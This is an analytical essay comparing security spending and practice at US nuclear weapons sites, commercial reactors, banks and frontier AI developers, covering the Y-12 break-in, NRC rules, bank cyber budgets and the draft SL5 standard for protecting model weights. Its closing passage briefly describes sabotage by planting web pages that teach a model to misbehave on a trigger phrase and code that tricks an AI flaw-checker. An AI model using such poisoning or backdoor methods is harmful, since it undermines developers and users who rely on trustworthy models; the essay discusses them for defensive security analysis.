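On 28 July 2012 three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12. They reached the building that stores much of the country's weapons-grade uranium, painted slogans on it, splashed it with blood and hammered on its wall. NNSA was then spending about $700 million a year on physical and personnel security. That was roughly a tenth of its weapons budget, a larger share than today.

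The Energy Department's inspector general found that the plant had the right kinds of equipment but had not kept it working. A camera that should have shown the intruders had been broken for months. After frequent false alarms, guards had come to expect nothing serious. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work, and the first officer to reach the activists did not immediately secure them. One contractor maintained the cameras and another employed the guards, which made it easier for problems to go unresolved.

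This kind of protection works only if sensors detect an intruder, someone then recognizes the alarm as real, and guards arrive in time. If each step works 90% of the time, the site stops 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of intruders. If broken cameras and false alarms reduce the second step to 10%, the site stops only 8%, even though it pays for the same guards and fences.

The three activists used bolt cutters to get past defenses that NNSA had designed to stop a far more capable attack. They did not get into the building, which had thick concrete walls, and they were not trying to steal uranium, so the break-in doesn't show that armed thieves would have succeeded. NNSA stopped nuclear work at the plant for about two weeks and put the contractor that managed the site in charge of the guards as well.

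## Commercial nuclear power plants

In the United States, utilities and other companies run the nuclear power plants, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, sets their security rules. The plants have few secrets, and the main danger is sabotage, because attackers who disabled a reactor's cooling could melt its fuel and spread radiation far beyond the site. The operator would pay for only part of that damage, so it would probably buy less protection than the public wants if the NRC let it choose.

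### Guards, fences and mock attacks

Like government weapons sites, commercial plants must be able to defeat a secret design basis threat. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* describes the general features the NRC has made public. Since 2007, operators have had to assume that attackers may come in several teams from several directions, know what to destroy, be willing to die, and combine an assault with a vehicle bomb.

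The operator identifies "target sets", groups of equipment whose combined loss could release radiation, and plans how to protect them. A protected area with fences, sensors and cameras surrounds the reactor. It contains vital areas, which have additional locks and alarms and are open to fewer employees.

The NRC requires at least ten armed responders on duty at each plant. Industry representatives said around 2010 that the country's 65 plant sites had more than 5,000 security officers, or about 77 per site. Staffing one post around the clock takes four or five officers, so 77 officers could fill 15 to 19 posts.

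At least once every three years, the NRC tests the guards with mock attacks, called force-on-force exercises. Guards from other plants play the attackers, who try to reach and "destroy" a target set. Both sides fire blanks and laser bursts. A second squad protects the plant in the meantime. The defenders know to within several hours when the attack will come, but not how.

In 2012 the NRC held 23 of these inspections, one of them at a fuel facility. Inspectors found deficiencies in eleven, mostly minor, and in one the attackers destroyed or damaged a complete target set. One failure in 23 is about 4%, but with so few inspections the true rate could plausibly be from well under 1% to about 22%. A plant that fails must add temporary protection, such as extra patrols, usually before the inspectors leave.

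### Ten percent or seven?

Two estimates of the cost of physical security come from overlapping teams at Idaho National Laboratory, a government nuclear research center. *Current Challenges, Constraints and Recommendations for Reducing Cost of Physical Security* (Yadav, Prescott and colleagues, 2019) puts it at about 10% of a plant's operating and maintenance costs but gives no source for the figure. *Risk-informed Physical Security Assessment for Nuclear Power Plants* (Yadav, Christian and colleagues, 2022) puts protection at about 7% of the total cost of generating power, with labor making up half of the protection cost. It cites two earlier works for the 7% but doesn't explain the calculation.

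The percentages probably describe the same spending. The 2019 report also estimates that operation and maintenance account for about 70% of a plant's total operating expenditure. Security's share of that larger total is therefore

10% × 70% = 7%.

This works only if "total operating expenditure" and "cost of generation" mean nearly the same thing. If the cost of generation were a broader total, and operation and maintenance made up only 60% of it, then 7% of the cost of generation would equal 11.7% of operation and maintenance.

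The number of guards allows a rough check of the 7% estimate. American reactors generate about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, which costs $24 billion at an assumed $30 per megawatt-hour. Seven percent of that is about $1.7 billion, and half of this amount, divided among 5,000 officers, is $168,000 each. That is high for a guard's pay, but it also has to cover overtime, benefits, managers and other security staff. The estimate is therefore plausible, though it could easily be a few points too high.

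Security accounts for a much larger share of staff than of cost. Utilities and others told the Idaho researchers that security forces made up nearly 20% of the workforce at several plants. If guards earned the average wage, they would account for 20% of payroll. For that to equal 3.5% of the cost of generation, payroll would have to be just 17.5% of that cost, which seems low for a nuclear plant. Either guards earn much less than their colleagues or the plants with 20% are unusual.

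Neither estimate includes slowdown. Slowdown probably has little effect on electricity production, because delays at the gate don't change a reactor's output, but maintenance crews do lose time to searches and escorts. The NRC estimated the cost of one small part of this in 2009, when it stopped requiring a security escort for some vehicles driven by people already cleared to be in the protected area. It expected the change to save the average site $15,000 a year.

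Security costs matter to operators because many have struggled to make a profit. An earlier Idaho study found that 63 of 79 plants lost money in 2016. Cheap natural gas probably hurt the industry more than the security rules added after the attacks of September 2001, although Yadav and colleagues blamed its economic troubles mainly on those rules, ahead of gas and subsidized renewable energy. By their percentages, removing all security would save about $2 of the $30 cost per megawatt-hour, and wholesale power prices in many regions fell by far more than that after gas became cheap.

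### The price of the 2009 rule

A more precise estimate from the NRC covers only a small part of what operators spend. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis and Backfit Analysis* estimated that the security rule the agency issued in March 2009 would cost the industry about $116 million up front and $39 million a year, in 2008 dollars. The average site would pay $1.8 million up front and about $595,000 a year after that.

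| Part of the rule | One-time cost ($ million) | Yearly cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 77.6 | 17.9 |
| Guard training, drills and fitness | 1.8 | 13.7 |
| Vetting and access | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| Keeping security from harming safety | 7.6 | 2.6 |
| Physical protection and security plans | 26.2 | −0.7 |
| Total | 115.7 | 38.6 |

Physical protection appears to save money each year because operators had already paid for most of it. In 2002 and 2003 the NRC issued four orders that strengthened the design basis threat and required, among other things, more guards, patrols and barriers, and stricter background checks. The 2009 analysis assumed that every plant already complied and counted only the costs the new rule added. Its $39 million is therefore a small part of the cost of reactor security, 2 to 3% of the roughly $1.7 billion a year implied by the Idaho estimates.

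This is the right method for deciding whether to adopt a rule, since the orders would stay in force either way. But if a regulator tightens security in ten steps and estimates the cost of each one separately, no single analysis shows the total. The NRC also didn't put a dollar value on the rule's benefits, which would have required knowing how often people would try to sabotage a reactor, and how often they would succeed with and without the rule.

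### Enemies of the United States

Operators do not have to be able to stop every attacker. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, exempted them from protecting against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". Officials had worried that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. The NRC later explained that the rule was mainly meant to clarify that private plants were not responsible for stopping attacks that only foreign militaries could typically carry out. The rule was still in force when the Congressional Research Service described it in 2014.

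Under the exclusion, the company handles a limited group of attackers on the ground, and the armed forces and intelligence agencies handle the rest. When the NRC strengthened the design basis threat in 2003, it described the new version as the largest threat that a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defeat under existing law. The limit thus depends on both what private guards can do and what attackers might do.

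The NRC left deliberate aircraft crashes out of the design basis threat and said that other federal bodies, including the military, would defend against them. It rejected a proposal to surround reactors with barriers of steel beams and cables. Operators must still plan for the fires and explosions that a crash could cause. Since 2009, the NRC has also required new reactor designs to withstand the impact of a large airliner without a major release of radiation.

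Critics think the limit is too low. In January 2009 NRC staff proposed assuming more capable attackers, but the commissioners split 2–2 and the proposal failed. Critics also say the design basis threat leaves out weapons that terrorists commonly use, such as rocket-propelled grenades. The industry replies that police and federal forces would help with an attack that overwhelmed a plant's guards.

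The 10% therefore pays for protection only up to a set level of threat, and it excludes what taxpayers spend on air defense, intelligence and police. The same fences and guards would give some protection against a small team of foreign agents. But a government could send more people with better weapons than the plan assumes, and the operator could lose the plant even if it had followed every rule. The 10% is thus a poor guide to what a company would have to spend to stop a state without government help.

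### Fewer guards through better models

The Idaho researchers argue that plants could meet the same threat with fewer guards if they measured security better. Inspectors judge exercises mainly as a success or a failure, so an operator can't easily tell which guard post contributes least. The usual calculation begins with the chance that a site detects the attackers in time to intercept them. If layer *i* detects them with probability *pᵢ*, then the chance of interception is

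*P*(intercept) = 1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)…(1 − *pₙ*).

If three layers each work 70% of the time, independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%. The system's effectiveness is that chance times the chance that the guards then win the fight. If they win 90% of the time, effectiveness is 0.973 × 0.90 = 87.6%. Risk is the likelihood of an attack, times the chance that the defense fails, times the damage.

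Yadav and colleagues consider this method too pessimistic because it treats the plant as lost once attackers destroy their target. The fuel may not be damaged until later, and in the meantime staff can connect portable pumps and generators. In their simulation of a hypothetical plant, counting this equipment cut the combined probability of core damage over four attack scenarios from 63% to 26%. The reduction varied by scenario, from 33% to 4% in one but only from 10% to 8% in another. They assumed that the equipment was already in place, so staff did not have to bring it from a storage building.

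They then removed the least useful guard posts one at a time. The attackers' chance of success was still below its starting value with four posts gone, but rose above it when the fifth was removed. Four posts take 16 to 20 people to staff, so a plant could save $2.4 million to $3 million a year by removing them, assuming each person costs $150,000 a year.

The saving may reduce safety. If a plant already owns the pumps, counting them lowers the calculated risk without making the plant any safer. Removing guards afterwards would raise the real risk, even if the calculated risk was no higher than before the pumps were counted. An operator could reasonably accept the smaller safety margin if the old one was larger than necessary. The formula can also underestimate the risk because it assumes that the layers fail independently, whereas an insider or a power failure might disable several at once.

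### Building security into the reactor

New reactors offer more room for savings because designers can move walls and doors before construction. One popular idea is to replace on-site guards with an off-site response force. Sandia National Laboratories, one of the weapons laboratories, examined this idea for a hypothetical small reactor and found no saving. The attackers would have time to take up strong positions inside the building, so the response force would have to be larger. The plant would also need expensive barriers to delay the attackers for at least 30 minutes.

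*Security-by-Design* (Evans and McCullough, 2025) redesigned the same reactor for on-site guards. It moved the offices out of the protected area, which removed cover for attackers and meant fewer employees needed close vetting. The first version put guards in armored positions at the corners of the building. In a tabletop exercise, these guards stopped five attackers but lost to eight. The second version replaced the corner positions with smaller, cheaper gun ports spread around the outside and inside of the building, and the guards beat all eight attackers without losing anyone.

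| | Off-site response | On-site response, final design |
|---|---|---|
| Security technology | $5.98 million | $6.66 million |
| Armed responders per shift | 10 | 4 |
| Other security staff per shift | 9 | 8 |
| Security staff employed | 76 | 48 |

The on-site design costs about $680,000 more for technology but employs 28 fewer people. At $150,000 a year each, those 28 people would cost $4.2 million a year, so the extra technology would pay for itself in about two months. The off-site figure also excludes the concrete barriers.

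The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the guards wait, because the researchers improved the layout at the same time. Real guards haven't tested the building either. Still, the result shows that a cheaper defense doesn't have to be weaker, at least when the designers start early. The design has only four armed responders and three other armed officers per shift, which is below the NRC's minimum of ten, so an operator would need an exemption or a rule change to use it.

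The NRC has considered such a change for advanced reactors, meaning small reactors and those that don't use ordinary water as a coolant. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for Alternate Physical Security Requirements for Advanced Reactor Proposed Rule* (2024) estimated that operators could save more than $200 million to $400 million, depending on the discount rate. Most of the savings would come from having fewer armed responders and moving the backup alarm station off the site. The NRC estimated the net benefit of the proposed rule itself at only about $80,000, because operators could already seek the same savings through case-by-case exemptions and the rule would mainly reduce paperwork.

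### The proposals of 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and reduce unnecessary burdens. The order covered security at existing plants. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the commissioners voted to have operators take over leading the mock attacks by 2028, while the NRC observes. The NRC (2026) defended the change by saying that it would keep the authority to review and approve the exercises' scenarios, and that plants could use their resources better.

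The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published in June, goes further. It would:

- drop the minimum of ten armed responders and let each operator work out how many it needs;
- let operators rely partly on police or other outside forces, or entirely on them with the NRC's prior approval;
- cut tactical drills from four a year to two, and require each guard to take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year;
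- exempt a plant from most physical security requirements if no attack within the design basis threat could cause a release above set radiation limits, even with no guards or staff to intervene.

Existing plants could keep their current programs. The NRC took public comments until 27 July. In the NRC's announcement of the proposal, its chairman, Ho Nieh, argued that the old rules reflected the threats and technologies of the past.

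Industry argues for such changes on the grounds that the present system is too conservative. Yadav and colleagues point out that mock attackers can describe how they would break through a barrier instead of doing it, and the exercise then stops while officials take them to the other side. Models of the attacks also leave out border security and police, and often assume that attackers who get inside will succeed, although they would still face more barriers and need technical knowledge to do serious damage. These are good reasons to think some exercises favor the attackers, but other artificial features favor the defenders, who know roughly when the attack will start.

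Critics worry more about how strong the attackers are and whether the guards are ready. In 2007 a video showed guards asleep at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Wackenhut, which employed guards at many American plants, also managed the mock attackers, and GAO questioned whether those attackers could be independent. Letting operators lead their own tests makes that concern more serious, because a plant that fails has to pay for improvements.

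Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has long pressed for stronger reactor security, criticizes the new proposal in the group's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026). He argues that the proposal's purpose is to save owners money and that local police lack the training and resources to replace the guards. He also objects to replacing the duty to prevent severe reactor damage with limits on radiation. By his reading, attackers could cause a larger release than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident did, and the plant's defense would still not count as a failure. He does welcome stricter protection for some fuels that terrorists could use in a weapon.

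The NRC answers that existing plants could meet the new objective by continuing to prevent severe damage. But the NRC would also let them choose the looser standard, so Lyman is right that the legal minimum would fall. How far actual protection fell would depend on how operators responded. The Sandia results suggest that an operator that had to pay for its own off-site force would save little. One that relied on the local police could save a great deal, because taxpayers would pay for the response.

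The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports nuclear power, backs many of the agency's changes in its September 2026 *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, but it also asks for guardrails and for the NRC to publish the commissioners' votes.

The NRC expects the June proposal to save industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, again depending on the discount rate. That is roughly $45 million to $52 million a year, or about 3% of the $1.7 billion that industry spends on security each year. Some of the savings come from changes to drug testing and fatigue rules. Either the proposal would change less than both sides suggest, or the estimate leaves out deep cuts that some operators would choose to make in their guard forces.

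Weaker rules that saved $50 million a year would be worthwhile only if they caused fewer than one successful attack every 4,000 years across all American plants, assuming each attack did $200 billion of damage. Neither the industry nor its critics can estimate the chance of an attack that precisely.

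## Banks and payment systems

Criminals attack banks every day, and foreign governments sometimes do too. Banks have long guarded cash with vaults and armed staff, but most published figures on their security spending cover cybersecurity.

### What surveys and supervisors found

The accounting firm Deloitte has worked with FS-ISAC, an organization through which financial firms share warnings about cyber threats, to survey security chiefs. In *Reshaping the cybersecurity landscape* (2020), 53 firms reported spending an average of 10.9% of their IT budgets on cybersecurity. That equaled 0.48% of revenue, or about $2,700 per employee. *Cybersecurity insights 2023* (2023) covers 61 financial institutions, just over half of them in banking and capital markets.

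The European Central Bank (ECB) requires the largest banks in the euro area, which it supervises, to complete a yearly questionnaire. Its *Annual report on the outcome of the 2020 SREP IT Risk Questionnaire* (2021) shows that more than 100 banks spent about €2.9 billion on IT security in 2019, out of €58 billion on IT overall. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, asks organizations in every member state for rough figures by telephone. In its *NIS Investments 2024* (2024), the median bank reported spending €4.0 million on security and €53 million on IT, with 20 security specialists among 170 IT staff.

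| Banks and year | Share of IT budget | Share of revenue | Share of IT staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail and corporate banks in the FS-ISAC survey, 2019–20 | 9.4% | 0.6% | – |
| Banking and capital markets, 2023 | – | 0.8% | – |
| Large euro-area banks, 2019 | 5% | – | – |
| EU banks, 2023 (ratio of medians) | 7.5% | – | 11.8% |

The ECB's 5% is probably the most reliable figure for its year, because banks had to answer. Deloitte's respondents volunteered, so they may care more about security than other firms do, and Deloitte did not check their answers. But the ECB's figure is old. The credit rating firm Moody's surveyed more than 1,700 bond issuers in all industries and found that the median share of technology budgets spent on cybersecurity rose from 5% in 2019 to 8% in 2023 (Insurance Journal, 2023). If euro-area banks followed the same path, they also reached about 8%, close to ENISA's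 figure.

The share has probably risen since. Moody's *Arms Race* (2026) reports, from a 2025 survey of 228 banks, that a growing proportion spend more than 10% of their technology budgets on cybersecurity. In a KPMG survey described in the Texas Bankers Association's *Survey shows more banks preparing for cyber attacks with AI rise* (2026), 92% of banking leaders were increasing their budgets for cyber risk. The ECB could settle the question for the banks it supervises, because it still asks each one for its security spending, IT spending and total budget (*IT Risk Questionnaire (ITRQ) Publication*, 2026).

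Trends in the smaller surveys are unreliable. In Deloitte's series, banks spent 0.3% of revenue on security in 2019, 0.6% in 2020, 0.88% in 2021 and 0.8% in 2023. Banks are unlikely to have tripled their spending in two years, and different firms answered each time. The figures for clearing houses, exchanges and payment processors are even less stable. Security fell from 15.2% to 8.2% of their IT spending in a single year but stayed at 0.8% of their revenue. Only seven such firms took part in the second survey.

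Deloitte attributes the decline after 2021 to spending cuts, but higher interest rates also increased banks' revenue. JPMorgan Chase's revenue, for example, rose by about 30% between 2021 and 2023. If a bank that spent 0.88% of its revenue on security had the same revenue growth and increased its security budget by 20%, that share would still have fallen to 0.81%.

### Two large banks

A few chief executives have said how much their banks spend on cybersecurity. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase told shareholders in 2019 that the bank spent nearly $600 million a year on cybersecurity and had more than 3,000 people working on it. Brian Moynihan of Bank of America said in 2021 that his bank spent over $1 billion. The table divides JPMorgan's amount by several totals for 2018 and Bank of America's by several totals for 2021.

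| | JPMorgan Chase, 2018 | Bank of America, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity spending | $0.6 billion | $1 billion |
| Share of technology budget | 5.6% of $10.8 billion | 10% of about $10 billion |
| Share of operating expenses | 0.9% of $63 billion | 1.7% of $60 billion |
| Share of revenue | 0.55% of $109 billion | 1.1% of $89 billion |
| Spending per employee | $2,300 | $4,800 |

JPMorgan's security spending was ten times larger as a share of its technology budget than as a share of its revenue. Its security staff were about 1.2% of its 256,000 employees. The share of operating expenses is the most useful measure for comparison with the weapons programs. By that measure, both banks are near the bottom of the 1 to 3% range that the Joint Security Commission gave for acknowledged classified programs. However, the banks' figures leave out most spending on vaults and branch guards.

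Bank of America's share is about twice JPMorgan's on every measure. The figures are three years apart, and neither executive explained what he had counted. One bank might have included staff who look for fraudulent payments while the other left them out.

The two statements also provide a check on estimates from surveys. American Banker's *Financial firms spend up to $3,000 per employee on cybersecurity* multiplied that amount by each bank's headcount and got about $750 million for JPMorgan and $600 million for Bank of America. The JPMorgan estimate was about 25% too high, and the Bank of America estimate was well below what Moynihan reported two years later.

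### The attacks on US banks, 2011–2013

From late 2011 to mid-2013, hackers repeatedly overwhelmed the websites of American banks by flooding them with traffic. In 2016 US prosecutors charged seven Iranians and said they had worked for companies serving Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The attacks hit 46 companies, mostly in finance, on a total of 176 days. Hundreds of thousands of customers could not reach their accounts online, and the companies spent tens of millions of dollars responding.

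If the total was $50 million, the average company paid about $1.1 million. US banks together earned about $141 billion in 2012, so they could easily afford it. The prosecutors' figure excludes the time customers lost and any business they took elsewhere.

Denial-of-service attacks like these block access to a website but do not by themselves let the attacker move money or change records. The campaign therefore tested only one part of the banks' defenses, and that part often failed for hours at a time. The *Washington Post* reported that the banks asked the National Security Agency for help, and that the US government asked 120 countries to cut off the hostile traffic. Banks' security budgets do not include the cost of that government work.

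Spending rose afterwards, though the attacks were only one of several possible reasons. In the spring of 2014 Dimon said that JPMorgan would be spending more than $250 million a year by the end of that year, or about 0.27% of revenue. That summer hackers stole contact details for 76 million households and 7 million small businesses from the bank. By 2018 its security spending had doubled as a share of revenue. At Bank of America, Moynihan recalled that spending had been $300 million to $400 million when he took over in 2010, and he put it at $400 million for 2015. If both figures are right, the budget grew little during the Iranian campaign and more than doubled in the six years after 2015.

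### The theft from Bangladesh Bank, 2016

In February 2016 hackers broke into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank and sent 35 payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held some of the country's reserves. US prosecutors later charged North Korean government hackers with the theft.

| What happened to the money | $ million | Share of attempted theft |
|---|---|---|
| New York Fed did not pay | 850 | 89% |
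| Returned from Sri Lanka | 20 | 2% |
| Returned from the Philippines in 2016 | 15 | 2% |
| Still missing at the end of 2016 | 66 | 7% |
| Total | 951 | 100% |

Luck accounts for much of the money saved. Reuters reported that the New York Fed stopped many of the orders because a bank's address contained the word "Jupiter", which was also in the name of a company under sanctions. In Sri Lanka, a spelling mistake in the recipient's name raised suspicion. The 89% is therefore a poor measure of how well either central bank had prepared.

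Bangladesh Bank had spent very little on protection. A police investigator told Reuters that it had no firewall and used second-hand network equipment costing $10 apiece. Basic equipment would have cost a tiny fraction of the $66 million, though it might not have stopped a patient, government-backed team. The case doesn't show whether spending $600 million a year would keep out the same attackers.

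SWIFT, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, responded with a security program for all its users. From 2017 it required them to meet 16 controls and report whether they had done so. If each of the about 11,000 institutions on the network spent $10,000 to comply, the total would be $110 million, more than the hackers got away with. The program could still be worth the money, because in 2021 prosecutors accused the North Korean group of trying to steal more than $1.2 billion from banks in several countries over about five years.

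### Does more spending buy better protection?

The ECB compared banks that had at least three board members with IT expertise to banks that had fewer. The 30 banks in the first group spent 8.7% of their IT budgets on security and took an average of 3 hours to detect a cyberattack. The others spent 4.3% and took 14 hours. Banks with expert boards may differ in other ways, and a few extreme cases could explain much of the gap in detection time. One bank reported an average detection time of 504 hours. If it was among the 80 or so banks in the second group, it added about six hours to that group's average.

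By contrast, Deloitte found in the survey where security spending ranged from 6 to 14% of IT budgets that firms that spent more did not necessarily have more mature security programs. The firms rated their own maturity, and a firm that has just discovered serious weaknesses may be spending heavily to fix them. Deloitte's *State of cybersecurity at financial institutions* similarly suggests that some large firms that reported spending as much as 20% may have been in the expensive early stage of building their defenses.

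### Software releases and lost time

Banks change their software constantly, so they could measure whether security slows them down, but they publish little about it. The ECB's data on changes to critical systems come closest. The number of changes rose by 25% between 2018 and 2019, from 1.08 million to 1.34 million, though the 2017 total was slightly higher than the 2019 one. Changes that caused problems fell from 50,720 in 2018 to 15,446 in 2019, or from 4.7% of all changes to 1.2%. Banks evidently can make more changes with fewer failures, but nobody knows how many they would have made under lighter controls.

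Better evidence about one common control, change approval, comes from outside banking. Google surveyed software workers in many industries for its 2019 *State of DevOps* report. Organizations that needed an outside board or a senior manager to approve important changes were 2.6 times as likely to be among the worst performers at delivering software. The report found no sign that these approvals reduced failures. This is only a correlation, and companies may add approvals because their software is already troubled. It still suggests that a rule can slow work without making it safer.

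Slow releases can also weaken security, because a bank has to test and approve security fixes as well as new features. Moody's found that banks took a median of 69 days to fix known software flaws, compared with 87 days across all industries. Attackers needed an average of 44 days to start exploiting a flaw. The gap between exploiting flaws and fixing them may grow, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software in the spring of 2026. Moody's expects that replacing old systems could divert resources from new products. It also expects the cost to weigh more heavily on small banks, as the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules do on small contractors.

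Even minor delays for ordinary staff could add up to a lot of lost work. If each of JPMorgan's 256,000 employees lost five minutes of an eight-hour day to logins and security checks, the bank would lose about 2,700 person-years of work a year, almost as much as its whole security staff provided. The five-minute figure is an assumption, and no bank appears to have published a measurement.

### Why a bank can afford to lose

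Most bank losses are financial, and they are small compared with what banks own. The $66 million missing from Bangladesh Bank was about 0.2% of the country's reserves of roughly $28 billion. If every order had gone through, the loss would have been 3.4%. Banks supervised by the ECB reported losing €72 million to IT disruptions of all kinds in 2023, according to the ECB's *IT and cybersecurity risks* (2024). That was about a fortieth of what they had spent on IT security in 2019. Significant cyber incidents rose from 77 to 137 in 2023, but none had a critical impact. The ECB warns that the worst kinds of attack are probably too rare to appear in such a small sample.

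Banks can also stop or reverse many payments, and more than 70% of the banks in the ECB's 2019 data had insurance against cyber risk. Insurance is less useful against attacks by states, because since 2023 the Lloyd's of London market has required its insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies.

Because the losses are in money, a bank can work out roughly how much protection is worth buying. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two professors at the University of Maryland, modeled a firm that faces a loss *L* with probability *v* if it spends nothing more on security. For two broad types of relationship between spending and risk, they showed that the best amount to spend, *z*\*, is limited by

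*z*\* ≤ (1/*e*) × *vL* ≈ 0.37 × *vL*.

A bank with a 5% chance each year of losing $1 billion has an expected loss of $50 million, so it should spend at most about $18 million a year to reduce that risk. This limit comes from a model that assumes the firm cares only about its average loss, which is reasonable for a bank that can survive a bad year. Later researchers found cases in which the limit does not hold.

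Some of what banks lose can't be recovered. A bank can replace a stolen card number but not a customer's date of birth. Moody's warns that a long ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's systems and demand payment, could destroy depositors' confidence and leave a bank short of cash. Some payment systems have no central authority that can reverse a transfer. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, and most of the theft could not be reversed. Bybit borrowed and bought enough cryptocurrency to cover its customers' balances within days, which was possible because units of a currency are interchangeable.

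Unlike stolen money, a stolen secret design can't be replaced. The Navy contractor that lost plans for an anti-ship missile in 2018 presumably still had its own copies, but no payment could undo what the thieves had learned. As with sabotage at a nuclear plant, much of the harm also falls on people other than the owner. Banks can learn from a theft in time to protect their remaining money, but a laboratory that improves its security after losing a design can protect only its other secrets.

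## Frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are private firms, like most banks, and both criminals and governments have reason to attack them. But their model weights are more like a weapon design than money, because a developer can't recover a stolen copy. Developers also publish less about their security spending than banks or nuclear agencies do.

### RAND's five levels

In 2024 a RAND team led by Sella Nevo defined five security levels for model weights. Each level is the protection a developer needs to stop attackers of a certain strength. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the team identified 38 ways to attack and estimated how feasible each was. The summary of the attackers below comes from Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to AI 2027, a fictional scenario about an AI race between the United States and China.

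| Level | Attackers it should stop | Budget, up to | Time | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyists | $1,000 | Several days | – |
| 2 | Professional hackers without a specific target | $10,000 | Several weeks | – |
| 3 | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | $1 million | Several months | About 10 |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by intelligence agencies | $10 million | A year | About 100 |
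| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion | Several years | About 1,000 |

State agencies carry out more than 100 level 4 operations each year, so a developer that stops at level 3 security has no reliable defense against routine state operations. Level 5 operations are much rarer and better funded. A level 4 operation has a budget of $100,000 per person per year, which may barely cover pay. A level 5 operation that lasts three years has about $333,000 per person per year, which leaves plenty for bribes and special equipment.

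Even $1 billion is small compared with a leading developer's revenue. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 billion every five or six days. But a company can't quickly buy the strongest attackers' skills or the access their governments built up over decades, and it has to close every route to its weights because the attackers need only one.

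Thiergart and colleagues define level 5 as protection that "could plausibly thwart" operations that only a few states could carry out, so a developer also can't fully test whether it has reached that level.

### Measures that cost money and measures that cost speed

Thiergart and colleagues published their first draft of the SL5 Standard in March 2026. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare and is mainly for developers close to automating their own research.

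The standard calls for a network with no outside connections. Inside it, "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive models and the few systems that must read their weights directly. Every computer on the network has to be in a "Red Zone", a sealed and shielded area built to the rules US intelligence agencies use for rooms where they handle classified information. The draft doesn't estimate what these measures would cost, but most of them would clearly either mainly add expense or mainly slow the work.

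| Measure | Cost in money | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded rooms and computer racks | High, mostly for construction | Low, though staff lose phones and video calls |
| AI chips with built-in protection | High, and chip makers need years of notice | Probably low once the chips arrive |
| Two encryption devices, from different makers, on each link between sites | Low | Low |
| Only tested and signed code in weight enclaves | Moderate, for testers and tools | High, because nobody can edit code as it runs |
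| Two authorized people for sensitive operations | Moderate, for extra vetted staff | Moderate, because one must wait for the other |
| A physical cap on data leaving an enclave | Low | Possibly very high for training across several sites |
| Screening of all incoming data | Moderate, for detectors and reviewers | Moderate, because new data waits in isolation |

The largest expenses are buildings and chips, which slow researchers relatively little once they are in place. Rules about code and outgoing data cost less to introduce but interrupt work every day. A developer could therefore reach level 5 while devoting a small share of its spending to security, yet still work much more slowly.

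Some of the expensive measures aren't yet on sale. The racks that hold the most sensitive models have to cut the power of escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth, because a state can reconstruct information from those signals. AI chips have to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, part of this protection depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial designs generally don't try to resist someone who takes the chip apart. Chip makers have to add such features before manufacturing starts, so a developer that waits until it feels threatened can't buy them in time.

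For vetting, the standard sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity and requires new checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Applicants fill out a private version of the US government's clearance form, and those at the top two levels must also be interviewed. But a company can't search government intelligence files, however much it spends, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against the attackers they have in mind.

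The cap on outgoing data is simple to analyze. If a thief could use the whole connection, the theft would take

time = size of the weights ÷ outgoing data rate.

Dean assumed that the largest models would take up about 8 terabytes at the end of 2026. Copying that much would take a thief 93 days at 1 megabyte per second and 25 years at 10 kilobytes per second, by which time the model would be worthless.

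The lower cap would also limit how much work the model could do for the company. Models produce text in tokens, short pieces of about four characters, so 10 kilobytes per second is about 2,500 tokens per second. If each copy of the model writes 50 tokens per second, only 50 copies could send all their text out of the enclave. A cap of 1 megabyte per second would allow 5,000 copies. The standard suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. If reasoning makes up nine-tenths of the text, removing it would raise the number of copies possible under the lower cap from 50 to 500.

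Training a model at several sites would be much harder. Under the standard, each enclave is in one building, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites might exchange updates by disk once a day, but they admit this could be unworkable. A developer might then have to build one giant data center instead of several smaller ones, spending more money to avoid slower training.

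### Protection from theft and from sabotage

The cap protects weights because they are so large that sending them out takes a long time. It protects research secrets much less. Dean compares stealing 2 terabytes of weights in a month with stealing 1 kilobyte of text that describes the month's best ideas. He calls the second about a million times smaller, but by his own figures it is two billion times smaller. Even at 10 kilobytes per second, the text would be out in a tenth of a second, and an employee could also just remember it.

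Saboteurs need to get material into a developer's systems, so limits on outgoing data hardly affect them. An attacker might plant web pages that teach a model to misbehave when a certain phrase appears, or code that tricks an AI system checking for flaws. Once such material is in the training data, the developer could damage its own model by training on it, without anyone breaking into the building.

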